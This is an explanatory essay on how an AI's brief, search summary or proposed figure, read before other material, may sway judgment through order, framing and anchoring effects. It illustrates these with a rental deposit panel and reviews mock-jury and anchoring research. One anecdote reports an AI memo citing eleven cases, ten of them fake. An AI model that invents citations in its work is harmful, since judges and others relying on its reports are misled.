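# Order and framing effects when an AI makes the first argument a person hears

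## What it means for an AI to speak first

An order effect is a difference in judgment that comes only from the sequence in which a person receives the same material. Psychologists have studied such effects for about a century, often with mock jurors, research participants who judge a simulated or recorded case. Order effects now matter well beyond the courtroom because many people read an AI's answer, summary or recommendation on a question before they have thought about it or heard anyone else. Speaking first may give the AI influence beyond the quality of its argument. Experiments can settle much of whether it does, provided the terms are clear.

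### A deposit dispute

In a dispute over a rental deposit, for example, the landlord holds 1,000 and wants to keep some of it because of a stained carpet, while the tenant wants all of it back. A panel of three, including one lay member without legal training, decides the case. The file contains the move-in inventory, move-out photographs, a cleaning invoice and a letter from each side. Before opening the file, the lay member reads a one-page brief that an AI has produced from it.

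The brief contains an argument (the tenant caused the damage) and a number (the landlord should keep 600 of the 1,000). It also frames the carpet's condition as neglect, though another writer could have called it ordinary wear.

Suppose some lay members read the brief before the file and others read it after. If the landlord does better with the members who read the brief first, the order effect is primacy, meaning that earlier material counts for more. The opposite result is recency, where later material counts for more. Testing for either effect requires comparing the two orders. Giving the brief to one group and withholding it from another measures the brief's whole influence, which is easy to mistake for an order effect.

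The 600 may act as an anchor, a number that a person sees before making a numerical judgment and that shifts that judgment towards it. A lay member who would have settled on 300 from the file alone might settle on 450 after seeing the 600, even if they reject the reasoning behind it.

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by how someone describes a matter, or which aspect they stress, when the facts stay the same. "Neglect" is a slightly awkward example, because landlords generally cannot charge for ordinary wear, so the word is partly a description and partly a verdict on the point in dispute. It is a framing only so far as the stain, the age of the carpet and the length of the tenancy are the same under either word. If the AI has found evidence of neglect in the file, the lay member ought to respond to that evidence. In real disputes, people often use AI to argue for ordinary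 wear instead. According to Property Industry Eye's *AI meets inventory reports*, a trade press article, property managers and adjudicators increasingly receive challenges to deposit deductions, written with ChatGPT or similar tools and full of references to "fair wear and tear".

The panel's procedure is AI-first, meaning the lay member sees the AI's view before forming or recording their own. Under a person-first procedure, the lay member would write down a view before seeing the AI's. The procedure's designer can choose either order, and can also delay the brief or present the tenant's case alongside it.

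### When the sequence causes an error

An order effect counts as an error because, by elementary probability, the same evidence should lead to the same conclusion in any order.

Let the question be whether the tenant caused the stain, and let the lay member start at even odds, 1 to 1. The file holds two relevant items. In a photograph, the stain has the round outline of a plant pot; suppose this is four times as probable if the tenant caused the stain as if the tenant did not. The move-in inventory contains the words "carpet marked", and suppose that entry is only half as probable if the tenant caused the stain as if the tenant did not. These two numbers, 4 and ½, are likelihood ratios. Under Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the starting odds by each of them:

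odds after both items = 1 × 4 × ½ = 2

That is 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. Reading the inventory first gives 1 × ½ × 4, which is also 2. The lay member puts the probability at 80% after seeing only the photograph, and at 33% after reading only the inventory. So a large change of opinion during the reading is not a sign of a mistake, as long as both orders lead to the same final probability.

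A reader who gives the later item only half its weight multiplies the odds by the square root of that item's likelihood ratio. The odds are then 4 × √½, or about 2.8, with the photograph first, and ½ × √4, or 1, with the inventory first. If the reader halves the weight of the earlier item instead, the two results swap.

| How the reader weighs the items | Photograph first | Inventory first |
|---|---|---|
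| Full weight to both | 67% | 67% |
| Half weight to the later item (primacy) | 74% | 50% |
| Half weight to the earlier item (recency) | 50% | 74% |

The AI's brief complicates this a little because the AI wrote it from the file, so it isn't independent evidence. The rule still holds, but the likelihood ratio of whatever comes later has to take into account what the reader already knows. For someone who has studied the file carefully, the brief may add almost nothing, so its ratio is close to 1. Someone who reads the brief first can reasonably adjust their estimate somewhat, but must then remember that the brief's conclusion is already based partly on the photograph. Suppose a lay member multiplies the odds by 3 for the brief and then by the full 4 for the photograph. They have counted the photograph twice and reach 12 to 1, or 92%, when the right answer is near 4 to 1, or 80%. People can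 make this mistake in either order, but it is probably easier to make when they read the brief first and don't yet know what went into it.

The order in which information arrives can also be informative. If a party held back an awkward document until the last day, a reader may treat the delay as evidence about the case. The standard applies where the order is arbitrary, such as when a software designer decides which panel loads first.

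It can still be reasonable to be persuaded by the AI. Suppose lay members who never see the brief let the landlord keep 300 on average, those who read it after the file allow 450, and those who read it before the file allow 550. The rise from 300 to 450 may be justified, perhaps because the AI noticed a detail in the invoice that lay readers tend to miss. People who object that following AI advice is not a bias have such cases in mind. The further rise of 100 is the order effect. The two groups that read the brief had the same file, so the right amount is the same for both, and at least one group's average misses it by 50 or more.

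It is still unclear which group that is. If the right amount is 550, the members who read the brief first got it right, helped by the order in which they happened to read. Finding out whether an order effect does harm requires cases with a known answer. A single decision can't reveal an order effect, because when a lay member reads the brief first and allows 550, we can't tell what the same person would have allowed in the reverse order. The evidence therefore comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different orders.

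### Where people meet the AI's view first

Search engines are the most common setting. In August 2026, 77% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and 59% said they see them often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Fewer people say they read them. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026*, based on a February survey of 5,119 adults, that 60% read the summaries and about four in ten use chatbots to search for information. In Morning Consult's *Americans Can't Look Away From AI Summaries* (2025), one adult in ten reported consulting nothing on the results page except the summary.

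Google places its AI summaries, called AI Overviews, above every other result except some of its own advertisements. How often they appear depends heavily on what people type. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed the browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025 and found an overview on about 18% of searches. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports an overall rate of 13.7%, with 64.7% for queries in the form of a question and 9.5% for the rest. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports an overview for 97% of the 499 English queries in its Google test. Much of this variation probably comes from the choice of queries, so no single percentage applies to all searches. The figure for questions is the most relevant to order effects, since a person who types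 a whole question is more likely to want an answer than a particular website.

Chapekis and colleagues found that users clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI overview, against 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits. They ended the browsing session after 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for query type and individual users' habits, but the data are observational and cannot show that the overviews caused them. The researchers also collected the results pages in April, after the browsing, so some panelists may have seen a slightly different page. Strictly speaking, a user who stops at the overview shows no order effect, because the AI's argument is the only one that person hears.

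These figures all record where the AI appears on the page. They don't measure whether the reader already had an opinion, so they overcount AI-first encounters by an unknown amount.

Courts offer a closer parallel to the deposit panel. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 answered. Just over 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, though only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The 60% figure is uncertain. On a later question, 51% said they do not use AI in their work, including fifteen judges who had just reported using some tool. Sampling error is about nine percentage points either way, according to the legal news site LawNext, and judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply.

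Legal research was the most common use, at 30%. Five judges (4.5%) used AI to inform decisions and two (1.8%) to make them. The AI's view may come first in more than these seven chambers, because a research tool can put an argument in front of a judge long before the judge is consciously deciding anything. The percentages don't show when in the process AI was used, but some of the written answers do. One judge consults AI "like a treatise, before beginning legal research". Another described staff who get an AI summary of an unfamiliar issue before they turn to the standard databases. A third described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI for its own version, which cited eleven cases, ten of them fake. Because the clerk had written the memo first, the clerk could compare it with the AI's.

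The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs private dispute resolution, already offers an AI-first arbitration procedure. The parties submit their evidence and check the AI's summaries of it. According to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page, the AI then summarises the key issues for a human arbitrator to review and edit, analyses those issues, and drafts a proposed award. The arbitrator revises the draft as needed and issues the decision. Both parties must agree to the procedure, and the AAA chose to start with construction disputes decided on documents alone. A human makes every final decision, but has the AI's complete draft before making it.

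An AI's argument can also appear under a person's name. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford University research found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. A judge who starts with the complaint in such a case may unknowingly read an AI's argument first.

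### Why trials are a good source of predictions

A trial has roughly the structure needed to study first arguments. Two sides argue from the same evidence, in an order the rules fix in advance, and at the end somebody records a decision, often as a number such as damages or a prison term. The argument in the AI's brief resembles an opening statement, the 600 resembles a claim for damages, and "neglect" is the kind of word a lawyer chooses carefully.

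Real verdicts are of limited use for studying order and framing effects, since a court normally hears a case once, in one order. Experimenters can take a single case, swap the speeches or change the sum claimed, and compare the decisions. *Judge AI* (2026), in which researchers gave a language model cases that human judges had already decided in experiments, points out that, unlike with published case law, the experimenter controls what varies and has all the materials the judges relied on. Such experiments go back decades, and most are far older than the AI systems whose influence they might help predict.

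Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a US magistrate judge in Colorado, cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and framing influenced decisions. In *Invisible Judgments* (2026), she also describes the bench memo, in which a law clerk sets out the questions to be decided, the sequence of events and the relevant precedents before the judge rules. Judges received these memos long before AI could write them. She writes that by the time of the ruling, "much of the deciding has already happened".

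Unlike many encounters with AI, a trial guarantees a second speaker. The lay member on the deposit panel has the tenant's letter in the file and must read it. Experiments that test the order of two speeches predict very little about a tenant who types the question into a search engine and leaves after reading the summary.

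## Predicting whether the first or the last argument wins

In German criminal trials the defendant speaks last, while under the US federal rules the prosecution gives both the first and the last closing argument (Engel, Glöckner and Timme 2017, *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*). The German rule helps defendants only if the last argument counts for more. According to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, Lawson, writing in a US law journal in 1968, thought the research of the time made it fairly safe to predict the opposite in jurors, a primacy effect in which the first argument counts for more.

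The best-known attempt to predict whether the first or the last argument will have more influence is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. Its predictions are specific enough to test, and some of them are wrong.

### The belief-adjustment model

The model describes a person who holds a belief between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) and revises it as evidence arrives. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, write the revision in roughly this form:

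new belief = old belief + w × (s − R)

Here s is the strength of the new item, from −1 to +1, and R is the reference point against which the person judges it. When the question is whether a claim is true, R is normally 0, so favourable items raise the belief and unfavourable items lower it. The weight w depends on what the person already believes:

- for a favourable item, w = β × (1 − old belief)
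- for an unfavourable item, w = α × old belief

The parameters α and β, each between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivity to unfavourable and favourable evidence respectively. When both are 1, a favourable item of strength 0.6 closes 60% of the gap between the current belief and certainty, and an unfavourable item of the same strength removes 60% of the current belief. So the more firmly someone believes a claim, the more a given piece of contrary evidence lowers that belief. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues also stress this point in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*.

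Suppose the lay member on the deposit panel starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tenant caused the stain. The landlord's argument has a strength of +0.6 and the tenant's −0.6.

| Order | Start | After one argument | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord first | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Tenant first | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

In the model, the last speaker has the advantage, which is called a recency effect. Under Bayes' rule, two equally strong opposing arguments would cancel. If the belief starts at 0.5, the landlord's argument might multiply the odds by 4 and raise the belief to 0.8, and the tenant's would then divide the odds by 4 and return it to 0.5. The person in the model instead ends up below 0.5 after hearing the tenant.

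For any pair of opposed arguments, the final beliefs under the two orders work out to differ by α × β × a × b, where a is the strength of the favourable argument and b is the strength of the unfavourable one (ignoring the minus sign). In the example, the gap is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. It doesn't depend on the starting belief, so it would be the same for someone who began at 0.2 or 0.9. Because the strengths multiply, the gap nearly vanishes if either argument is weak. With strengths of 0.6 and 0.1, it is only 0.06.

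If both arguments point the same way, order makes no difference. Favourable arguments of 0.6 and 0.3 raise a belief from 0.5 to 0.86 in either order. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) make the same predictions in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, with strong recency for conflicting information and no order effect for consistent information. In the experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), conflicting evidence produced recency, which was stronger when the items were further apart in value. Training meant to help people with the task did not remove the recency effect.

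An experiment with 315 physicians, published by Bergus and colleagues in 1998, allows a closer check. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) gives the physicians' average estimates of how likely it was that a patient had an infection. The estimates started at 0.67, rose to 0.78 after the history and physical examination, and fell to 0.51 after the laboratory results. Among physicians who saw the laboratory results first, they fell to 0.44 and then rose to 0.59. In the model's terms, the laboratory results removed 35% of the belief in one order and 34% in the other, almost exactly the constant fraction that the formula requires. The history and examination closed 33% of the gap to certainty when they came first and 27% when they came last, which fits the formula less well. The 2012 paper favours a rival model that borrows its mathematics from quantum theory, in which judging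 one item changes the point of view from which a person judges the next.

All of this assumes step-by-step judgment, in which people revise their opinion after each item. In end-of-sequence judgment, they give one opinion after hearing everything. Hogarth and Einhorn thought that people then form an early impression and adjust it once for everything that follows, usually by too little, which produces primacy. They made an exception for complex material, where the evidence is unfamiliar or each item contains a lot of information. This material is hard to hold in mind, so people update as they go even when asked only for a final opinion. For long series, they expected a pull towards primacy, because people tire and adjust less to each new item.

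| Evidence | Step-by-step judgment | End-of-sequence judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Pull towards primacy | Pull towards primacy |

The deposit file is short and complex, so the model predicts recency whichever way the panel collects its opinions.

### How an early leaning can favour the first speaker

The formula treats the strength of an argument as fixed, but someone who already leans towards the landlord may find the tenant's letter less convincing than a neutral reader would. This possibility is the main reason to expect primacy.

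Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo, then at Cornell University, tested this with mock jurors. In their first experiment, according to Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions*, they gave 126 students packets on a mock civil case, with background facts, opening arguments and witness affidavits, and gave similar packets to another 122. The students interpreted new evidence as favouring whichever side they already thought was ahead, which Carlson and Russo called predecisional distortion. They also found it in prospective jurors, according to Newswise's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001).

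Carbone (2015), in *It Must Have Been Him*, describes research by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon in which participants first rated pieces of evidence in unrelated vignettes, such as how likely it was that an eyewitness had identified the right person. They then read a trial containing the same kinds of evidence, gave a provisional leaning, and rated each piece again before and after their verdict. A person's ratings of different items were largely uncorrelated in the vignettes, but by the end they had shifted to fit the verdict. People who acquitted now found the evidence for innocence more believable and the evidence for guilt less so, while people who convicted had moved the other way. Participants split about evenly on the verdict, yet nearly all gave the highest or next-highest level of confidence.

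Researchers call these movements coherence shifts. Carbone found them in 306 mock jurors with the order of the evidence randomised, so one particular sequence can't explain them. Leaning towards guilt or innocence partway through also biased how participants read later ambiguous evidence, and they didn't notice that their ratings had moved. A follow-up study with public defenders found no coherence shifts.

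Distortion favours whichever side is currently ahead, which may not be the side that spoke first. A strong reply can take the lead, and distortion then favours the reply. Distortion also has to be large to outweigh the overshoot in Hogarth and Einhorn's formula. In the worked example, an early leaning would have to cut the strength of the opposing argument from 0.6 to 0.375 just to bring both orders back to 0.5.

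The measured shifts are much smaller. In their two experiments, Engel and colleagues found that ratings of the evidence moved towards the participant's verdict by 4% and 5% of the rating scale. A move of 5% on the model's scale, which runs from −1 to +1, would cut the opposing argument from 0.6 to 0.5. The two orders would then end at 0.40 and 0.60, which is still a recency effect, but the gap would fall from 0.36 to 0.20. The comparison is rough because the two scales don't measure quite the same thing. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) reaches a compatible result using a separate mathematical model. In that model, people with a confirmation bias are still influenced more by the last opinion they hear, except under conditions where a contrary opinion drives them further away from it.

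### What mock jurors and judges did

D. C. Pennington's *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (1982) reports the best-known experiment supporting primacy. Pennington argued that earlier researchers had found recency because their materials were too unlike a trial. The experiment kept the structure of a criminal trial and varied the order of the witnesses and of their testimony. Guilty verdicts were most common when the strongest prosecution witnesses, and the strongest parts of their testimony, came first.

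Kristi Costabile and Stanley Klein reported the reverse in 2005. Their mock jurors convicted more often when the critical incriminating evidence came from the last witness than when it came from the first. The pattern held whether or not the evidence was admissible. Their analysis suggested that memory was part of the reason, since jurors more easily recalled what they had just heard.

Engel and colleagues set out to test the two accounts against each other. In the case they gave participants, a company accuses an employee, Hans, of stealing money from its safe. Few people knew the access code, and a confident eyewitness places Hans at the scene, but somebody else saw him shortly afterwards in a place hard to reach in that time. Participants saw each of the twelve pieces of information only once, on screen. Midway through, the researchers asked about half of them which verdict they leaned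 towards, expecting this to strengthen any primacy effect.

In the first study, 221 people saw either the incriminating evidence first or a balanced mixture. Temple Law School reports that, in the published version, 32% of the incriminating-first group voted to convict, compared with 40% of the balanced group. Chance could explain that difference, but the drop in the estimated probability of guilt was statistically significant. The second study had 332 participants and added a group that saw the exculpatory evidence first. Compared with the balanced order, putting the incriminating evidence first made a guilty verdict less likely by roughly 10 percentage points, and putting the exculpatory evidence first made it more likely by almost 15.

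The participants who gave a halfway leaning show how thoroughly people can reverse themselves. These are the values from the researchers' statistical model of the second study:

| Order of the evidence | Leaned towards guilty halfway | Final estimate that Hans was guilty | Final guilty verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 60.5% | 53.3% | 32.6% |
| Balanced | 26.7% | 59.5% | 45.0% |
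| Exculpatory first | 11.9% | 64.1% | 57.6% |

The group most inclined to convict at the halfway point ended up the least inclined. Within each order, people who had leaned towards guilty early on still gave final estimates about 24 points higher than those who had not. Some of that gap may reflect how strict or lenient people were to begin with, but the later evidence outweighed any effect of early leanings. Coherence shifts were about the same size in every order, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these shifts commit people to the first side's story.

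Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, varied how often participants gave judgments. All 159 participants read a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British mother accused of killing her children, with four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Among the 81 who gave a judgment after every item, the average final probability of guilt was 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence did, and verdicts followed the same pattern. Among the other 78, who gave judgments only after each set of four, order had no detectable effect.

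In a second study, 93 people judged the first side's evidence item by item and the other side's all at once. The order effect was again too small to detect, with averages of 61% and 55%. Recency seems to have appeared only when people judged the last side's evidence one piece at a time.

Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each item of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent, and calculated what Bayes' rule implied. The participants who judged step by step came close to the calculated result. If they combined the evidence roughly correctly but still reached different final judgments, they must have judged some of the evidence differently depending on when they saw it. In Hogarth and Einhorn's formula, by contrast, the strength of each item stays fixed and people adjust their beliefs by the wrong amount.

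Mock jurors are mostly students or online volunteers, but for *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) recruited 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training in Poland. Participants read summaries of six real criminal cases, each split into an incriminating half and an exculpatory half. On a scale from 0 to 1, final ratings of guilt were higher when the incriminating half came last, by 0.14 for judges, 0.12 for prosecutors, 0.08 for attorneys and 0.21 for lay people. The differences between the groups could have been due to chance. Participants worked through booklets at home, so nobody could check that they read the halves in the right order, but a supervised follow-up with students also found this recency effect.

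Across this literature, more studies have found recency than primacy. The review in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) lists eleven studies that found recency, one (Pennington's) that found primacy and one that found both. It leaves out several older studies that other reviewers count as evidence of primacy, including one by Stone in 1969 and one by Wells, Wrightsman and Miene in 1985.

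### Why the experiments disagree

Response mode accounts for part of the conflict. Qiao and Lagnado's results support this, as does a 1998 experiment by José Kerstholt and Janet Jackson, which found recency whenever people judged after each item. When people judged only at the end, recency appeared only if they had received background information. In Wojciechowski and colleagues' study, rating the first half of a case made the final rating more extreme in the direction of the second half. Heard, Rakow and Foulsham revisited the physicians' task in 2018 and found no order effect. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier researchers having asked for an initial judgment.

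But mode doesn't predict direction well. Costabile and Klein found recency with a single judgment at the end. Engel and colleagues did too, and stating an interim leaning made no difference in their experiments. Stone's participants marked a tentative verdict after each side and still showed primacy. Yearsley and Pothos found in 2016 that the more often people gave intermediate judgments, the less likely they were to abandon their initial belief. Experimenters control when people report an opinion but not when they form one. Someone who watches twelve facts appear one after another on a screen may well update after each of them without being asked. The safest reading is that judging step by step makes recency more likely and judging at the end makes any order effect smaller. The model predicts recency when people judge complex evidence at the end of a sequence, which held in Engel and colleagues'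 experiments but not in Qiao and Lagnado's. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that their case may not have been complex enough, but they also note that participants may have been fitting the evidence into a single story, which would make its order matter less.

The strength of the evidence explains the size of the order effect better than its direction. In *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (2021), mock jurors read a homicide trial with two strong and two weak pieces of evidence. They convicted more often when the last piece was strong than when it was weak. A further study, with a different trial and six pieces of evidence, tested for primacy and found none. Pennington had also moved strong evidence to the front but got the opposite result, so strength alone can't explain the difference. The size of the effect does fit the multiplication rule, in which order has little effect when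 the argument on either side is weak. When McKenzie, Lee and Chen paired a strong prosecution with a weak defence in 2002, the two orders gave probabilities of guilt of 0.72 and 0.75, a very small recency effect.

A weak argument can also hurt the side that makes it. Barnett and colleagues ran a game in which two contestants could see five sticks hidden from the judge. One contestant argued that the sticks averaged more than five inches and the other that they averaged less, and each could show the judge one stick. Of the 723 participants, 485 expected a contestant to show the strongest evidence available. When the first contestant's stick gave only weak support, these people's belief in that contestant's side fell from a neutral 50 to about 35 on a scale of 100. They seem to have reasoned that a contestant with a better stick would have shown it. The other 238 stayed at 50. In the belief-adjustment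 formula, this expectation amounts to a higher R. If a reader expects at least 0.3 from an advocate, an argument of 0.1 counts as −0.2.

Pennington's own explanation was realism, but it has not held up well. Wojciechowski and colleagues used real cases and working judges, which made their study more realistic than most mock-jury studies, and they found recency. None of these studies reproduced the length of a trial. Qiao and Lagnado's experiment took nine minutes, and Engel and colleagues' first study took about 45, including questionnaires. If long proceedings tire people so that they adjust their beliefs less, as Hogarth and Einhorn supposed, these experiments would not show it.

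What the first speaker does may better explain which argument wins. Most of the experiments that found recency set one body of evidence against another, while some of those that favour the first speaker put an interpretation before the evidence. Wells and colleagues found more acquittals when the defence made its opening statement before the evidence than when it waited. Pyszczynski and Wrightsman found in 1981 that a long opening statement by the defence reduced guilty verdicts only if the prosecution's had been brief, which suggests that a full preview from one side may weaken the effect of the other's. In a 1990 study by Kassin, Reddy and Tulloch, one side explained an ambiguous piece of evidence before or after participants watched it. The earlier explanation had more influence on people who enjoy effortful thinking, while the later one had more influence on people who don't. This account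 is a conjecture, since these studies differ in many other ways, but it matters for AI because an AI summary is often an interpretation of material that the person has yet to see.

### Predicting the direction for an AI's argument

For a particular encounter, a designer can work through these questions in order.

1. Will the person read anything after the AI's argument? If not, there is no order effect to predict.
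2. Does the later material conflict with it? If everything points the same way, expect little or no effect.
3. Is the AI's text one argument among others, or a guide to evidence that the person has yet to see? For opposed arguments, expect recency. For a guide to ambiguous evidence, primacy becomes a real possibility.
4. When does the person form and record a judgment? Judging item by item strengthens recency. A single judgment at the end usually weakens the order effect and may remove it.
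5. Is the material long enough that the person will tire or start to skim? If so, move the prediction towards primacy.
6. How strong are the two sides? Multiply the strengths for a rough size, and expect little if either side is weak.

The procedure is for disputes and could mislead someone designing a shopping assistant. According to Temple Law School, early impressions do seem to carry through to the final decision in some other areas, such as consumer choice.

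In one version of the deposit panel, the software shows the AI's argument for the landlord, then the tenant's letter, and asks the lay member to move a slider after each. Because the arguments are opposed and the member judges them step by step, the expected result is recency, and the landlord does worse by going first. If the AI's argument has strength 0.5 and the letter 0.4, the member's belief that the tenant caused the stain rises from 0.5 to 0.75, then falls to 0.45. In the other order, it falls to 0.30, then rises to 0.65. The strengths are guesses, but the gap of 0.20 is close to what Qiao and Lagnado measured in their step-by-step group (0.19) and what Wojciechowski and colleagues measured in lay readers (0.21).

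The outcome is much harder to predict under the panel's actual procedure, in which the lay member reads the brief, then the whole file, and decides once at the end. The tenant's letter comes later and should benefit from recency, though a single decision at the end probably shrinks the effect. But the photographs and the entry "carpet marked" are ambiguous, and the brief has already described them as neglect, which could favor primacy. A small effect in either direction would not be surprising. The earlier illustration, in which members who read the brief first awarded the landlord 100 more than those who read it last, assumed primacy, but the trial experiments give no particular reason to expect that result over its opposite. Primacy is easier to predict if the file runs to eighty pages and the member skims it, since the brief may then be the only thing they read with care.

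Unlike Engel and colleagues' participants, the lay member can return to earlier evidence. Someone who reads the brief, works through the file and then reopens the brief to write the decision has read the AI's argument both first and last. A designer trying to predict whether the first or the last argument will win should find out what is on the screen when people decide.

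## Estimating the pull of the first number

If the deposit panel decides that the tenant caused the stain, it still has to choose an amount, and the AI's brief has already proposed 600 of the 1,000. The belief-adjustment model barely covers amounts, so the relevant research is on anchoring. Most of these experiments compare people who saw different numbers, or people who saw a number with people who saw none. Very few test for an order effect by swapping the order of two numbers.

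### The anchoring index

Suppose one group of lay members reads a brief that proposes 200, and another reads the same brief with 600 instead. The awards below are invented.

| Figure in the brief | Awards to the landlord | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150, 200, 250, 280, 300, 400, 500 | 280 |
| 600 | 200, 300, 350, 400, 450, 600, 1,000 | 400 |

The anchoring index divides the difference between the medians by the difference between the anchors:

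anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The index here is (400 − 280) / (600 − 200), or 0.30. An index of 0 means the figure made no difference, and an index of 1 means the awards moved as far as the figure did. At 0.30, an AI that overstates the right amount by 100 costs the tenant about 30. The index uses medians because one extreme award, such as the 1,000 in the second group, can shift an average far.

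A third group, whose brief contains no figure, would show which anchor had more effect. If that group's median were 300, the 600 would have moved awards by 100 out of a possible 300 (0.33), and the 200 by 20 out of a possible 100 (0.20). Research on AI advice often uses a related measure, weight of advice, which compares a person's final estimate with their own first one.

### Why a number pulls

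Psychologists disagree about why anchors work, and the main accounts make different predictions about an AI's figure.

In the oldest account, insufficient adjustment, a person starts at the anchor, moves away from it and stops too soon. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version in which the person repeatedly checks whether a number is plausible, changes it if not, and stops at the first plausible value. A lay member who considers anything from 200 to 450 plausible starts at the AI's 600 and stops near 450. If the brief had proposed 50, the same member would have stopped near 200. Insufficient adjustment predicts that people in a hurry will stay closer to the AI's figure.

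Röseler and colleagues tested that prediction in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no detectable effect of time limits on anchoring in any of them. The first study was a weak test because people worked at a similar pace with or without a limit. Participants estimated the lengths of 30 rivers, and most of those with a time limit completed 12 to 17 in about two minutes, or seven to ten seconds per river. Those without a limit took about nine seconds per river. In two of the other studies, where people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options, the anchoring effect itself largely vanished. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current version of the account, but they still think some kind of adjustment model is the most promising.

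According to the selective accessibility account, a number affects which evidence comes to mind. A lay member who wonders whether 600 is too much first considers whether it could be right, and so thinks of the cleaning invoice and the plant-pot outline. Those facts are then the easiest to recall when choosing an amount. If this is correct, the AI's number can change how a person sees the file even when the AI gives no argument for it. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes an experiment in which legal professionals threw dice to set a sentencing demand and then sorted words into incriminating and exculpatory. Those who had thrown a high demand recognised the incriminating words faster. Röseler and colleagues, however, think later studies have falsified this account.

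In the scale distortion account, the anchor changes only how large other numbers seem. Next to 600, an award of 350 seems modest, so a member whose opinion of the damage hasn't changed writes down a bigger number to express it. The effect should then fade once the member thinks about another amount, such as the invoice total. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) had 512 people compare each of thirteen objects with a number from a simulated slot machine, and only then estimate all thirteen sizes in metres. Each random number still pulled the estimate for its own object, despite twelve other questions on the same scale in between. Going from the lowest possible anchor, 1, to the highest, 1,000, raised estimates by about 234 metres, equivalent to an index of about 0.23 calculated from averages. The number people had considered just before each estimate had little effect, so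 the other amounts in the deposit file probably won't erase the effect of the AI's 600.

None of the accounts has been established as correct. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered set of experiments with 1,968 participants, reported results that fit adjustment better than selective accessibility. Anchors had more effect on people whose minds were busy with something else. The anchor's precision and a page break between the anchor and the estimate made little or no difference. Whichever theory is right, rounding the AI's figure or moving it to an earlier screen is therefore unlikely to weaken its effect much.

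### How large the effect is

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 93 effects from 29 studies of damages and sentencing. The studies had 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. Effects are given as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. People who saw an anchor differed from a control group by d = 0.58, and those who saw a high anchor differed from those who saw a low one by d = 0.91. If awards in the deposit case typically varied by 150 around their average, these differences would be about 87 and 137. Unlike the anchoring index, d doesn't account for how far apart the anchors were, so it doesn't show what share of an error in the AI's figure would carry over to the award.

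Both numbers are probably too high. The pattern of results suggested that studies with weak effects had often gone unpublished, and correcting for this reduced d to 0.40 and 0.62. The correction is rough because such methods work badly when the true effect varies between studies.

Bystranowski and colleagues also looked at whether expertise protects people and whether a relevant number has more influence than an irrelevant one. These are the uncorrected values of d:

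| | Anchor against no anchor | High against low anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals and law students | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Irrelevant or inadmissible number | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Number from one of the parties | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| Objectively informative number | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Professionals were slightly less affected in both kinds of study, but chance could explain every difference in the table, and the 0.65 comes from only two effects. Englich reports that judges with experience of criminal cases felt more certain of their sentences than other judges, but the prosecution's demand influenced them just as much. According to *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, most tasks for measuring an individual's susceptibility have very low reliability, so it is hard to select resistant people for a panel.

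*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a more recent meta-analysis of anchoring in general, reports an average effect of g = 0.825 across 2,601 effects (g is almost the same measure as d). The average remains large after extensive corrections for publication bias. But anchoring shrinks or disappears when people see a number without comparing it with anything, when the number measures something other than what they are estimating (a length before a price, for example), or when they know or can assume that the number is random. Rewards for accuracy and training against the bias are also associated with smaller effects, though rewards made little difference in the metastudy.

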